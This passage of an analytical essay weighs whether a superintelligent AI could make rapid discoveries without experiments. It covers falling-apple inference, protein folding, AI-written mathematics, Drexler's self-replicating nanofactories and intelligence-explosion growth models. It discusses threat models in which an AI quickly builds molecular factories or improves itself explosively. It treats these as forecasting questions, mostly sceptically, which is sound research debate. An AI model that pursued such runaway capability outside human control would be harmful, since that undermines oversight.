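If both theories predict the same frames, the last factor is 1 and the odds don't change. Suppose general relativity takes 20 more bits to write down than Newton's theory. Under Solomonoff's weights, the odds start at about a million to one in favor of Newton's theory and stay there until an observation distinguishes the two.

A webcam can't supply that observation. Near the Earth's surface the two theories differ by less than one part in a billion, which is under a nanometre for an apple that falls one metre. If each pixel covers a millimetre, the difference is about a million times too small to see.

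Three frames are barely enough to reveal even a falling apple's acceleration. At 30 frames a second, the apple moves 1.1 cm further between the second and third frames than between the first and second. Two frames couldn't show this difference, which is presumably why Yudkowsky chose three. But any three positions fit some constant acceleration exactly, so the reasoner would need a fourth frame to test whether the acceleration is constant.

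The characters in the story also need more data. After years of work on the first grid, they still have two rival theories. The first 128 bits of the second grid are strong evidence against one theory, and the characters have to make a major revision to the other after seeing the third grid.

### Falling apples as evidence

titotal, a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym, examined the apple example in 2023. titotal takes the claim to be that three frames would give Newton's law of gravity a high probability, and that one frame of an apple and one of grass would give general relativity a fairly high one. This is stronger than what Yudkowsky wrote. titotal acknowledges a weaker reading, in which the AI merely invents the equations, but replies that a monkey at a typewriter could also write them down.

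titotal argues convincingly against the stronger reading. Newton's law says that all masses attract each other, yet two apples dropped side by side fall without visibly approaching each other. Anyone who knew nothing about the Earth would count this as evidence against the law. For two 0.1 kg apples half a metre apart, the attraction is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, billions of times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze. Each apple would move about 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds (titotal calculates about 0.1 nanometres, having forgotten to divide the force by the apple's mass). No webcam could detect either movement.

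Other theories fit the video just as well. The ground might pull on everything equally, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. To prefer Newton's explanation, the reasoner would have to assume an unseen object about 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple. The reasoner also couldn't tell that gravity weakens with the square of the distance, because the Earth's pull changes by only about three parts in ten million over a one-metre fall.

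Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects on Earth in the 1790s. He needed a ball weighing about 160 kg, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. titotal concludes that scientists have to isolate one variable at a time, and that no amount of intelligence can replace the right observations. The two pictures in the article were computer graphics, made with software that contained neither theory of gravity.

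The spaceship theory supports Yudkowsky's argument more than titotal acknowledges. Einstein started from the idea that someone in a closed room can't tell gravity from steady acceleration. A reasoner that considered the spaceship theory would therefore have good reason to put general relativity on its list, though the video still couldn't confirm it.

### Defences of the claim

Some readers defended Yudkowsky by appealing to simplicity. Newton's law is approximately true if general relativity is, so observing the law wouldn't favour either theory. A mind as familiar with curved geometry as people are with flat geometry might find Einstein's equation as simple as Newton's law. These readers pointed out that a theory can be short to write down and still take a huge amount of computation to simulate, and that Solomonoff's weights depend only on the length.

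They are right about the weights. But titotal replied that general relativity looks simple to someone who already knows about electromagnetism and the constant speed of light, as Einstein did. Without that knowledge, a rule that things accelerate downwards at a constant rate is simpler than either theory and fits the frames equally well. The person who argued most carefully that general relativity is simple declined to defend the claim about three frames.

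Others argued that a few images could hold enough information to identify the laws of physics, since the known laws might fit into a kilobyte and the images can hold megabytes. However, a hypothesis that predicts a video also has to describe a camera, an apple and a planet, and neighbouring pixels mostly repeat the same information. A more promising suggestion is to study the light in the images instead of the apple's fall. A real photograph contains shadows, light bent by water droplets and coloured fringes from the lens, and these might lead a reasoner to the laws of optics and eventually to relativity. titotal doubted this because a webcam records only three colour values for each pixel, too few to reconstruct a spectrum.

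Researchers have tested a much easier version of the task. Science News' *Here's how we could begin decoding an alien message using math* describes a method for finding the shape of an image from a string of bits alone. The researchers tested it on an enlarged version of the Arecibo message, a picture that astronomers beamed into space in 1974. They tried arranging the bits at widths of up to 200 pixels, and the likelihood score was highest at 138, the correct width. The method also worked on an audio file and a three-dimensional MRI scan. Someone who knows an image's width would still have to work out what the image shows.

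In a 2022 contest inspired by the story, readers received an unexplained file and worked out the formula behind it in two days. The organiser thought the puzzle was too easy. The file used a standard number format and contained every step of the process, whereas scientists usually have only scattered measurements of a much larger system.

### The Archimedes argument

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) argues from history that reasoning alone is not enough for discovery. Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, asks why Archimedes, who found the volume of a sphere and came close to inventing calculus, didn't also discover relativity. He answers that Archimedes was intelligent enough but lacked the knowledge that people accumulated over the next two thousand years. That knowledge included algebraic notation, long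 records of the planets' positions and the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887, which looked for differences in the speed of light in different directions and found none. Luuk argues that a superintelligence would face the same constraint.

Luuk treats missing reasoning and missing evidence alike. Inventing algebra took time and thought but no experiments. A thousand copies of Archimedes working for centuries might have managed it, and software can be copied and run quickly. But even an unlimited number of copies of Archimedes couldn't have deduced the result of the Michelson–Morley experiment, because the laws they knew didn't determine it. The history therefore supports Luuk's argument only where the missing knowledge came from observation.

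Luuk accepts that mathematics is an exception. For physics, he points out that theorists predicted the Higgs boson, a fundamental particle, in 1964, but the prediction became knowledge only when experimenters detected the particle in 2012. He is right that the prediction needed confirmation, but it also gave experimenters something specific to look for. A superintelligence that still needed experiments might need far fewer of them.

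Luuk tries to quantify the benefit of intelligence with a model in which an agent tests one hypothesis after another. With probability β it picks the best hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks at random from a pool in which a fraction r is productive. Its chance of a productive choice is

β + (1 − β)r.

If 1% of hypotheses are productive (r = 1%), an agent with a β of 0.9 chooses a productive one 90.1% of the time, and an agent with a β of 0.1 does so 10.9% of the time. The first agent is therefore about 8.3 times as fast. This ratio can't exceed 0.9/0.1, or 9, however small r becomes. In Luuk's simulations, even an agent that always picked the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time with slow tests, compared with 9.4 when tests were a hundred times faster.

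These results follow largely from the model's assumptions. Every test takes a fixed time no matter which agent runs it, and the agents can't design a quicker experiment, learn more from a single result or run several tests at once. Good scientists save time in all of these ways. Luuk says the simulations illustrate his argument and aren't an empirical model of real AI systems.

### Protein folding

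Protein folding is a case in which people made predictions about AI and could later check them. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. In 1969 the biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that the number of possible shapes is enormous. If each of 100 links can take three positions, the chain has 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes. Trying all of them at ten trillion a second would take about 10²⁷ years, yet many proteins fold in less than a second.

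Computer scientists later proved that predicting how a protein folds is hard in simplified models. In one, a protein is a string of two kinds of bead on a grid, and the best fold puts as many water-repelling beads as possible next to each other. In 1998 two teams proved that finding the best fold is NP-hard. As with other worst-case results, this doesn't show that the folds of proteins in living cells are hard to predict. Evolution has mostly kept chains that fold reliably, and a predictor can exploit whatever they have in common.

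People still expected AI to solve the problem despite the proofs. In *That Alien Message*, the humans solve the aliens' equivalent of protein folding "over a century or so" and use the result to build nanomachines.

Since 1994 a contest called CASP has tested predictions of protein shapes every two years. The organisers give each team the amino-acid sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have found but not yet published. The main score is the average of four percentages, which are the shares of amino acids that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (tenths of a nanometre) of the right position. A prediction with percentages of 70, 90, 98 and 100 scores 89.5.

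At CASP14, the 2020 protein structure prediction competition, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 overall and 87.0 for the hardest group of proteins. Scientists regard a score of about 90 as roughly comparable to a laboratory result. The hardness proofs therefore didn't rule out AI predicting the structures of natural proteins, even with a system like AlphaFold 2 that is nowhere near a superintelligence.

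But AlphaFold 2 relied on experiments. It learned from roughly 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined over half a century, mostly by firing X-rays at crystals. Determining them again would cost about $17 billion, at a common estimate of $100,000 each. AlphaFold 2 also compares a protein with related proteins from other species, because amino acids that tend to change together during evolution often touch in the folded protein.

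A better method might need less data. OpenFold, an open-source rebuild of AlphaFold 2, came fairly close to full accuracy when trained on about 10,000 structures. Another route is to simulate the physics. In 2011, a specially built supercomputer folded a dozen small proteins in simulation by calculating the forces between atoms, but scientists had tuned the formulas for those forces partly with experimental data.

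AlphaFold 2 solved only part of the protein folding problem. It usually predicts one final shape for a protein, but not how the protein folds into that shape or moves as it works. It does poorly on regions that have no fixed shape and often misses the effect of a single mutation. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to DNA and to many drug-like molecules, but a predicted fit doesn't show whether a drug is safe or helps patients.

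### What limits the returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, discusses such limits in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He borrows an idea from economics. An air force that is short of planes gains nothing from more pilots, and in the same way a project may gain little from more intelligence if it lacks something else. He lists five factors that can hold intelligence back:

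- the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow only so fast and many experiments have to wait for earlier results
- a lack of data, as in particle physics, where theorists have many ideas but too few measurements to choose between them
- intrinsic complexity, including chaos
- constraints from people, such as laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials
- the laws of physics

A formula from computing, Amdahl's law, shows how much the first factor could matter. If a fraction f of a project's time is waiting that nobody can shorten, and AI does everything else s times faster, the whole project speeds up by

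1 / (f + (1 − f)/s).

If 40% of a project's time is unavoidable waiting and the rest goes 100 times faster, the whole project goes only about 2.5 times faster. A tenfold speed-up requires the waiting to be less than 10% of the original time.

Amodei nevertheless thinks AI could increase the rate of major discoveries in biology tenfold or more. This is consistent with the formula, because a laboratory can run many projects at once and make more discoveries a year even if no single project goes faster. He also expects AI to reduce the waiting over time, for example by inventing cell tests that replace animal tests.

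Amodei's main evidence is that scientists could have made some discoveries much earlier. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. He adds that the same few researchers often make several major discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. These are good reasons to think that intelligence matters in biology, but they don't establish a tenfold speedup. His examples are all ideas that worked, so they can't show how many equally attractive ideas failed when tested. Amodei also runs a company that sells AI, though he says that everything in the essay could be wrong.

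The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on the obstacles. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society gradually. They distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful applications, and getting people to adopt them. They expect the economic and social effects to come slowly, partly because AI must learn many tasks from real-world experience, which takes time and can put people at risk.

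Narayanan's slides use radiology as a case study. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades. Narayanan says this doesn't seem to be because anyone has identified something radiologists do better than AI, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. The example is good evidence that adoption can lag behind ability, but much weaker evidence about how fast AI could make discoveries, since a research laboratory can use a new tool without the approval a hospital needs.

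*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply by oliviahelens, argues that the essay underestimates how different superintelligent AI would be from earlier technologies. It also suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, which may explain its appeal but isn't evidence against its argument. The difference between AI and electricity matters here because an AI that does research could help build better instruments or plan better trials, whereas electricity couldn't redesign factories to make better use of itself. Some readers of Amodei's essay similarly argued that nobody can be confident that his bottlenecks can't be bypassed. Amodei already allows for this in the long run, so they mostly disagree with him about speed.

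### Mathematics and biology in 2026

Mathematics is the best case for discovery by reasoning alone, because a proof needs no evidence beyond the axioms. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, mostly the work of an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had posed about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Even if each manuscript counts as a separate result, the total is equivalent to about 90 days of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

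Checking the manuscripts is slower. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after the release because a sign error had ruined an argument in one and the other two relied on it. OpenAI also corrected 14 others. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked through 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, and only one had a computer-checked proof. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had proofs in Lean, the proof-checking language. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable but thinks some contain errors, possibly serious ones.

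Mathematicians need to understand even a correct proof before they can build on it. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved but couldn't understand the paper. If one expert needed two weeks for each of the 372 groups, reading them all would take more than 14 years. Mathematicians can share the work, and Lean can check the logic, but neither makes an obscure proof useful to people who want to build on it.

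Someone also has to confirm that a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers, and that the website listing the problems called them "open" only because its owner didn't know of a solution. The origin of a result was disputed again in September 2026, when two mathematicians accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas in its work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which the company denied.

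A similar question came up in biology the same month. Reuters reported Anthropic's statement that its Claude AI had helped discover a novel enzyme system. But the New York Times reported that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. Both accounts could be true, since helping with a discovery doesn't mean making it alone. If the group is right, though, Claude was working with the results of years of research, so the discovery isn't an example of reasoning without experiments.

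Researchers could find out how much Claude added by using the design of CASP. They would give a model only what biologists knew before a certain date, record what it predicted about an enzyme that nobody had yet described, and then test the prediction. Lean can often check a formal proof within minutes, but testing an enzyme means making it and measuring what it does, which can take weeks or months.

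## Molecular manufacturing, a detailed design not yet buildable

The humans in Yudkowsky's story move from protein folding to building nanomachines, and writers on superintelligence often name the same technology as something a real AI could achieve. This technology, *molecular manufacturing*, would use machines smaller than a bacterium to build products by guiding chemical reactions one at a time. Drexler's *Nanosystems* is the most detailed argument that this is possible. It grew out of his 1991 MIT doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation*, which he wrote under Marvin Minsky.

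The technology interests these writers because its factories could build more factories. If each one made a copy of itself every day, one factory would become more than a thousand in ten days and more than a million in twenty. At that rate, an AI that invented the technology could turn a small laboratory into a large industry within weeks. Nobody has built such a factory, so the case for it still rests mostly on calculation.

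### Holding a molecule in place

In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift through a liquid and collide at random, and chemists choose conditions that favour the reactions they want. Drexler's alternative is *mechanosynthesis*, in which an arm presses a reactive molecule against a chosen spot on a workpiece. The molecule bonds there, and the arm fetches another. In 1981 Drexler suggested designing proteins as a first step towards machinery that could position reactive groups this precisely. By 1992 he had designed an arm to be made of stiff, diamond-like material. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, it would be 100 nanometres long and 30 nanometres wide, with 49 parts apart from its base.

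Heat makes every atom in the arm jiggle, so a nanoscale arm can hold its position only if it is extremely stiff, as MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* explains. The arm behaves like a spring. If pushing its tip sideways by a distance x takes a force sx, then s is its stiffness, and at temperature T the tip's typical sideways displacement is

σ = √(kT/s),

where k is Boltzmann's constant. Drexler's arm has a stiffness of about 25 newtons per metre, which at room temperature makes σ about 0.013 nanometres. That is less than a tenth of the length of a bond between two carbon atoms.

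Rare large errors do more harm than typical ones. The chance that the tip is more than a distance r off target at a given moment is

e^(−sr²/2kT).

For an r of 0.1 nanometres, this is about 1 in 13 trillion. Because stiffness appears in the exponent, an arm a fifth as stiff would be that far off about once in 400 tries. If the reaction can tolerate 0.107 nanometres instead of 0.1, Drexler's arm misses once in 10¹⁵ tries, which is the error rate he calculated for it.

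The physics here is more than a century old, and engineers have measured the stiffness of diamond. But the formula covers only errors in which a molecule ends up in the wrong place. A molecule in the right place can still form the wrong bond or come away with the arm. Drexler had no experiments showing how often that would happen.

### Errors over millions of steps

Errors add up in molecular manufacturing as they do in a quantum computer without error correction. If each step has a one in a million chance of going wrong, only about 37% of products that take a million steps will be flawless.

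The smallest complete system that Drexler described has about 20 million atoms. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reports that this system could tolerate one error in 100 million operations. If each atom takes one operation, about 82% of copies would be flawless at that error rate. At one error in a million operations, only about one copy in 500 million would be flawless.

Existing chemistry is much less accurate than Drexler's figure of one error in 10¹⁵. A machine that synthesises DNA fails at roughly one step in 200, so only about 37% of strands 200 units long come out right. Cells copy DNA with about one mistake in a billion, but only by checking and repairing the copy, and their error rate is still a million times higher than Drexler's.

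A factory could also test every block of atoms it builds and throw away those that fail. Suppose it makes one error per million steps and each block has 1,000 atoms, so one block in a thousand is faulty. If the tests catch 99% of the faulty blocks, a 20-million-atom machine made from 20,000 blocks will contain 0.2 faults on average, and 82% of the machines will be flawless. Testing is therefore as useful here as making the chemistry a hundred times more reliable. But the factory would need a quick way to find a single misplaced atom, which is also a hard problem.

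Even an error rate of one in 10¹⁵ would leave about 50 billion faults in a kilogram of diamond. Large products would have to work despite some faults, so Drexler includes spare parts in his designs.

### From one arm to a factory

A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. One arm placing a million atoms a second would need 1.6 trillion years to assemble them. Doing it in an hour would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ arms, but if each has about four million atoms, they would weigh only about a gram in total. Drexler's claim that tiny machines could be very productive therefore passes a simple check. The claim depends on a scaling law that says a part a million times smaller can move back and forth a million times as often at the same speed.

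The arms would make only small pieces. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes Drexler's factory as a series of ten stages, with progressively larger machines that take in small organic molecules and, in roughly an hour, join the pieces into a product of about a kilogram and 20 centimetres across. Each stage has to make parts about seven times as wide as the last to get from one nanometre to 20 centimetres in ten stages.

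Drexler expected such a factory to give off heat on the order of a kilowatt. If every placement wasted as much energy as it takes to break a carbon–carbon bond, the heat would be about eight kilowatts, so his estimate requires reactions that waste less than about an eighth of that bond energy. Being wrong about the heat would matter less than being wrong about the error rate, because running the factory more slowly would reduce the heat but wouldn't fix a reaction that produces the wrong bond.

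| Quantity | Approximate figure | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Jitter of the arm's tip | 0.013 nanometres | Textbook physics and the known stiffness of diamond |
| Misplaced molecules | 1 in 10¹⁵ | Textbook physics, if the reaction tolerates about 0.1 nanometres |
| Wrong reactions in the right place | Must be very rare | Mostly untested chemistry |
| Speed of each arm | A million steps a second | Standard theory of reaction rates, applied to untested reactions |
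| Output of the factory | 1 kilogram an hour | Arithmetic, if every other figure holds and the parts work together |
| Heat | On the order of a kilowatt | Theory of friction, plus untested reactions |

The step from arm to factory is the least detailed. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, a later proposal for such a factory, says that earlier theoretical work had given "only incomplete and fragmentary answers" about how people could use molecular machines in practice.

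### Smalley's fingers

Chemists objected to molecular manufacturing before *Nanosystems* appeared. In *Critique of Nanotechnology*, Garfinkel (1990) reported that the MIT chemist Robert Silby complained that Drexler treated molecules as rigid, when they vibrate and bend. Drexler answered this in *Nanosystems* by calculating how much they vibrate. Garfinkel also argued that a robot arm could easily pick up a single atom but might not have enough energy to let go of it. Drexler replied that the arm would handle reactive groups of atoms, and admitted that some of his language had suggested otherwise.

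Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, a family of carbon molecules, later made a similar objection famous. He argued that a machine would need several fingers to control all the atoms around a reaction. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, he said, they would be too fat to fit and too sticky to release what they held. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces four letters in which the two men argued about this objection.

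Drexler replied that his machines had no such fingers. The atoms of a molecule stay bonded to their neighbours during a reaction, so the arm needs to hold only the molecule. Enzymes do precise chemistry without fingers, and so do ribosomes, which assemble proteins in cells.

Smalley responded to the comparison with enzymes by arguing that if the machine used them, it would need water, and then it couldn't make silicon, steel or most other materials of modern technology. If it didn't use enzymes, Drexler would have to explain a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries". Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. They would bring molecules together with conveyors and arms, and prevent most side reactions by keeping unwanted molecules apart. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer would choose different conditions or a different product.

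Smalley wrote in the last letter that pushing two molecules together usually produces some reaction, but not the one you want. He expected the reactions that worked reliably to make up "a very, very short list", and he still argued that the arm would need something like an enzyme at its tip.

Like Bickerton, Smalley began with a limit on one class of machine and applied it to another. His claim about water was also too strong, since the chemist Alexander Klibanov had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents with very little water. The short list is a much better objection because it concerns the step on which Drexler's argument depends most. Drexler replied mainly by referring to calculations in his book, but Smalley didn't show that the list must be short. Smalley also went too far when he treated the lack of a working strategy as Drexler's implicit admission that the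 idea couldn't work. No one had a working strategy for a fusion power station in 2003 either, and that didn't show that one was impossible. Drexler called for an independent scientific review, and the US National Research Council published one in 2006.

### Jones on surfaces and the missing path

Drexler told Smalley that his analysis had withstood a decade of scientific scrutiny. But the physicist Philip Moriarty, commenting on the physicist Richard Jones's blog, guessed that he and Jones were among very few physicists who had read Drexler's book *Nanosystems*. With so few experts checking it, the book could easily have gone ten years without a refutation even if it contained errors.

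In Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, Jones called *Nanosystems* careful and found no obvious errors that would quickly invalidate it. He also agreed that machines can work at this scale, because living cells are full of them. But cells show only that soft molecular machines can work in water, not that stiff ones that work like tiny car factories are possible.

Jones thought that supporters underestimated the forces between surfaces at the nanoscale and *Brownian motion*, the constant battering of small objects by the molecules around them. Shrinking an object a million times in each direction reduces its weight by a factor of 10¹⁸ but its surface area by only 10¹², so sticking matters far more relative to weight. Jones expected the worst trouble in machines that work at ordinary temperatures and pressures. Drexler's factory keeps its arms in a sealed, inert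 space and allows for their jitter at room temperature, so the objection applies less to the arms than to any parts exposed to the outside world. Jones also complained that many essential mechanisms in the book were "black boxes", with a stated function but no worked-out design.

*Nanosystems* works backwards from the finished factory to simpler systems that engineers might build first. The sequence starts with blocks that assemble themselves in liquid, then moves to soft machines that work in solution, and then to stiff machines in an inert space. Jones's strongest objection was that nobody had explained how to get from the soft machines to the stiff ones. Supporters at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology had called a working fabricator plausible within a decade. Jones thought this highly implausible even if scientists had already understood all the underlying science, and nobody built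 one in that decade.

Drexler moved away from diamond as a starting point. *Eric Drexler Renounces Diamond, Takes Vow of Poverty, Praises Fool's Gold* (2008) quotes him as saying that making diamond was "both difficult and unnecessary" at the current stage of research. Fool's gold, or pyrite, is roughly a quarter as stiff as diamond. A pyrite arm of the same shape would stray by 0.1 nanometres about once in 1,900 tries, compared with once in 13 trillion for diamond. But a rod's resistance to bending rises with the fourth power of its thickness, so making the arm about 40% thicker would restore the lost stiffness.

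The chemistry is harder to replace. Moriarty pointed out that hydrogen-coated diamond is one of the few surfaces whose atoms stay in a simple, regular arrangement while a tool works on them one site at a time. He expected every other material to have its own surface problems.

### What laboratories have built

In 1990 Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM wrote the company's initials by dragging 35 xenon atoms across very cold nickel with the tip of a microscope. In 2003 a Japanese team used purely mechanical force to pull single silicon atoms out of a surface and put others back. When Moriarty wrote his comments, about 15 years after the IBM experiment, he knew of no experiment that had carried out any of the reactions described in *Nanosystems*.

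Researchers have since come closer. In 2017 a group at the University of Alberta used a microscope tip to press single hydrogen atoms onto chosen silicon atoms, where they bonded. More recently CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company, reported using a specially designed molecule to repeatedly pull hydrogen atoms off a silicon tip. Removing hydrogen to leave a reactive spot is one of the basic operations in Drexler's scheme.

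These are still very small numbers of atoms. In 2016 a team in Delft stored a kilobyte of data by arranging more than 8,000 gaps in a sheet of chlorine atoms, but the sheet was flat and the team moved the gaps with electric current rather than mechanical force. Building Drexler's smallest system would require about 20 million placements in three dimensions, which would take a single tip 38 years at one placement a minute.

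Chemists have made faster progress with soft machines. A British team built a molecular arm that picks up another molecule, moves it and releases it when the acidity of the solution changes. Other researchers fold DNA into boxes and other shapes, and in 2022 David Baker's group reported computer-designed proteins that assemble into an axle and a rotor. This work fits the first stages of Drexler's plan, but it hasn't yet provided the path from soft machines to hard ones that Jones asked for.

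### The attempt on diamond

Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who wrote *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, tried to build with diamond from the start. In a plan that Lifeboat published, they estimated that about $5 million over five years could pay for placing carbon on a diamond surface and building very simple structures. They warned that the whole project could easily take twice as long and cost ten times as much.

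The computational physicist titotal, who criticised Yudkowsky's falling-apple example, reports in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023) that the collaboration hoped to have commercial factories by 2030. It published about a dozen peer-reviewed articles, and as far as titotal could tell, every publication was theoretical or computational. A Foresight Institute list of work on diamond between 1998 and 2004 is similar, with titles that begin "Theoretical studies" or "Simulations".

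titotal examined one representative article in detail. It describes a tool that carries a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface. Attaching the pair to the surface releases about 3 electronvolts of energy (breaking an ordinary carbon–carbon bond takes about 3.6). Removing the tool while leaving the pair behind then takes about 5, but removing the tool with the pair still attached takes only about 3. In the simulations, a tool with germanium atoms at its tip failed to leave the carbon behind four times out of five, and a silicon version failed every time. A stiffer arm wouldn't help, because the tool is already in the right place.

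A later article from the collaboration reported that a more advanced simulation left the carbon behind every time. titotal found this surprising but wasn't sure how to judge it. One reader suggested that the energies might be misleading because they left out vibrations, which can make an apparently less favourable outcome the more likely one. The simulations also showed that two of the tools would fuse if their tips touched, so a factory would have to keep its tools well apart.

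The only experimental team to join the project was led by Moriarty, who had begun as a critic. He told titotal that his team abandoned the work on diamond after ten months. Apparently only one group had ever imaged the individual atoms on the surface the team needed, and without images nobody could tell whether a placement had worked. The team turned to silicon and used a tip to flip pairs of surface atoms between two positions.

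The experimenters therefore could not use the calculations about the best tool for diamond, at least until someone could image the surface. titotal thinks a theorist would easily miss this kind of obstacle. The inability to image the surface also hindered inspection, which a factory would need unless its chemistry were almost perfect.

### Whether an AI could build it quickly

titotal guesses that at the current rate of research, Drexler's kind of nanotechnology is at least 60 years away, if it is possible in practice. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence could be far quicker. In his account it would design proteins, use them as tools to make better tools, and work up to Drexler's machines in a few stages. He also treats calculations like Drexler's as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could build. But a bound on the performance of finished machines doesn't limit how long anyone would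 take to develop them.

In reply, titotal considers the next decade or so and assumes that AI doesn't improve itself explosively. AI would write code faster and reduce the computing some simulations need. But a good quantum simulation can take weeks on a supercomputer, whereas a program can play a hundred thousand games of Go a minute. People would still have to order parts, prepare samples, maintain equipment and find out why the last experiment failed. A robotic laboratory could do much of this, but someone would first have to build it without molecular machines.

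Some readers objected that this assumption leaves out the kind of AI that Yudkowsky had in mind. That is fair, and titotal answered that the article was about one proposed technology and did not claim to refute AI risk. Another reader doubted that simulations lasting weeks would hold back a patient AI, and expected AI to find faster approximations to the quantum equations. In 2025, Microsoft researchers published an approximation of this kind, called Skala, which calculates some energies of small molecules to within about 0.04 electronvolts. If it worked as well on surfaces, it would be accurate enough to distinguish the 3 and 5 electronvolts in the diamond example. But it wouldn't have enabled Moriarty's team to image the diamond.

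One critic suggested that a million superintelligences working for a year could probably invent the technology. titotal doubted that they could set up enough experiments in that time, and thought the laboratories alone might take more than a year to build. The critic replied that similar reasoning in 1600 would have ruled out cars and flying machines. titotal answered that a forecast of "at least 100 years" would have been correct. The critic responded that extrapolating from the pace of progress in 1600 would have given something more like 5,000 years, because world output took about 600 years to double then and takes about 20 now. This is a good reason to distrust titotal's estimate of 60 years, but a much weaker reason to expect success within one year, since growth in the whole economy doesn't show how much AI could speed up this particular project.

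By the Amdahl formula from the previous section, an infinitely fast designer would still need 12 years if 20% of the 60 years is waiting that faster thinking can't shorten, and about 14 months if only 2% is. Nobody has measured this share for molecular manufacturing, and an AI could reduce it by running many experiments at once or inventing a better microscope.

Readers also argued about how much the failure on diamond should count against the wider claim that a superintelligence could invent something equally powerful. Some said diamond was only an example. Others replied that if supporters choose an example because it is the clearest they have, and it then fails, they should lose at least a little confidence. The second group is right, but how much confidence supporters should lose depends on how many other routes there are. With two independent routes that each have a 30% chance of working,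 the chance that at least one works is 51%, and ruling out one lowers it to 30%. With ten independent routes at 7% each, ruling out one lowers the chance only from about 52% to 48%.

Two people can make the same forecast when one mainly doubts that the machines could work and the other mainly doubts that anyone could build them soon. Suppose one person thinks there is a 90% chance that Drexler's factories are possible, but a 5% chance that a superintelligence could build one within five years if they are. Another puts the first chance at 10% and the second at 45%. Both therefore see a 4.5% chance that a superintelligence could build one within five years. If an experiment placed carbon on diamond reliably a thousand times in a row, the second person would have to reconsider, but the first already expected such a result. The first would learn more from seeing an automated laboratory do Moriarty's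 ten months of work in a week.

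## Growth models of self-improving AI

In judging how fast AI could develop molecular manufacturing, titotal assumed that AI would not improve itself explosively. The statistician I. J. Good had argued in 1965 that it would. He imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so the machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

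A machine that is better than people at design could probably produce a better successor than they could. But an intelligence explosion also requires machines to get better at finding improvements at least as fast as improvements get harder to find. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that an explosion may not follow if ideas get harder to find or if research runs short of something else. Chalmers, who defended a version of Good's argument, gave an example of how it could fail. If a 10% gain in intelligence lets a machine make a successor that is only 5% better, which makes one 2.5% better, and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%, however many generations follow.

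People also disagree about what counts as an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues use the term for AI capability becoming infinite in a finite time, which is physically impossible. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses it for years of progress happening in months or less. That paper's 22 authors include employees of OpenAI and Anthropic.

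### Research labour and harder ideas

A simple model makes Good's missing premise explicit. Let S be the quality of AI software, measured so that when S doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Let L be the amount of research labour. The growth rate of S is

g = c × L^a × S^(−b),

where c is a constant. The exponent a measures how much extra labour helps. It is 1 if doubling the researchers doubles the growth rate, and less if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If b is 0.5, the same researchers improve the software half as fast once it is four times as good.

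If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, L rises in proportion to S, and the growth rate becomes proportional to S^(a−b). Growth is then faster than exponential if a is greater than b, exponential if they are equal, and slower than exponential if a is smaller.

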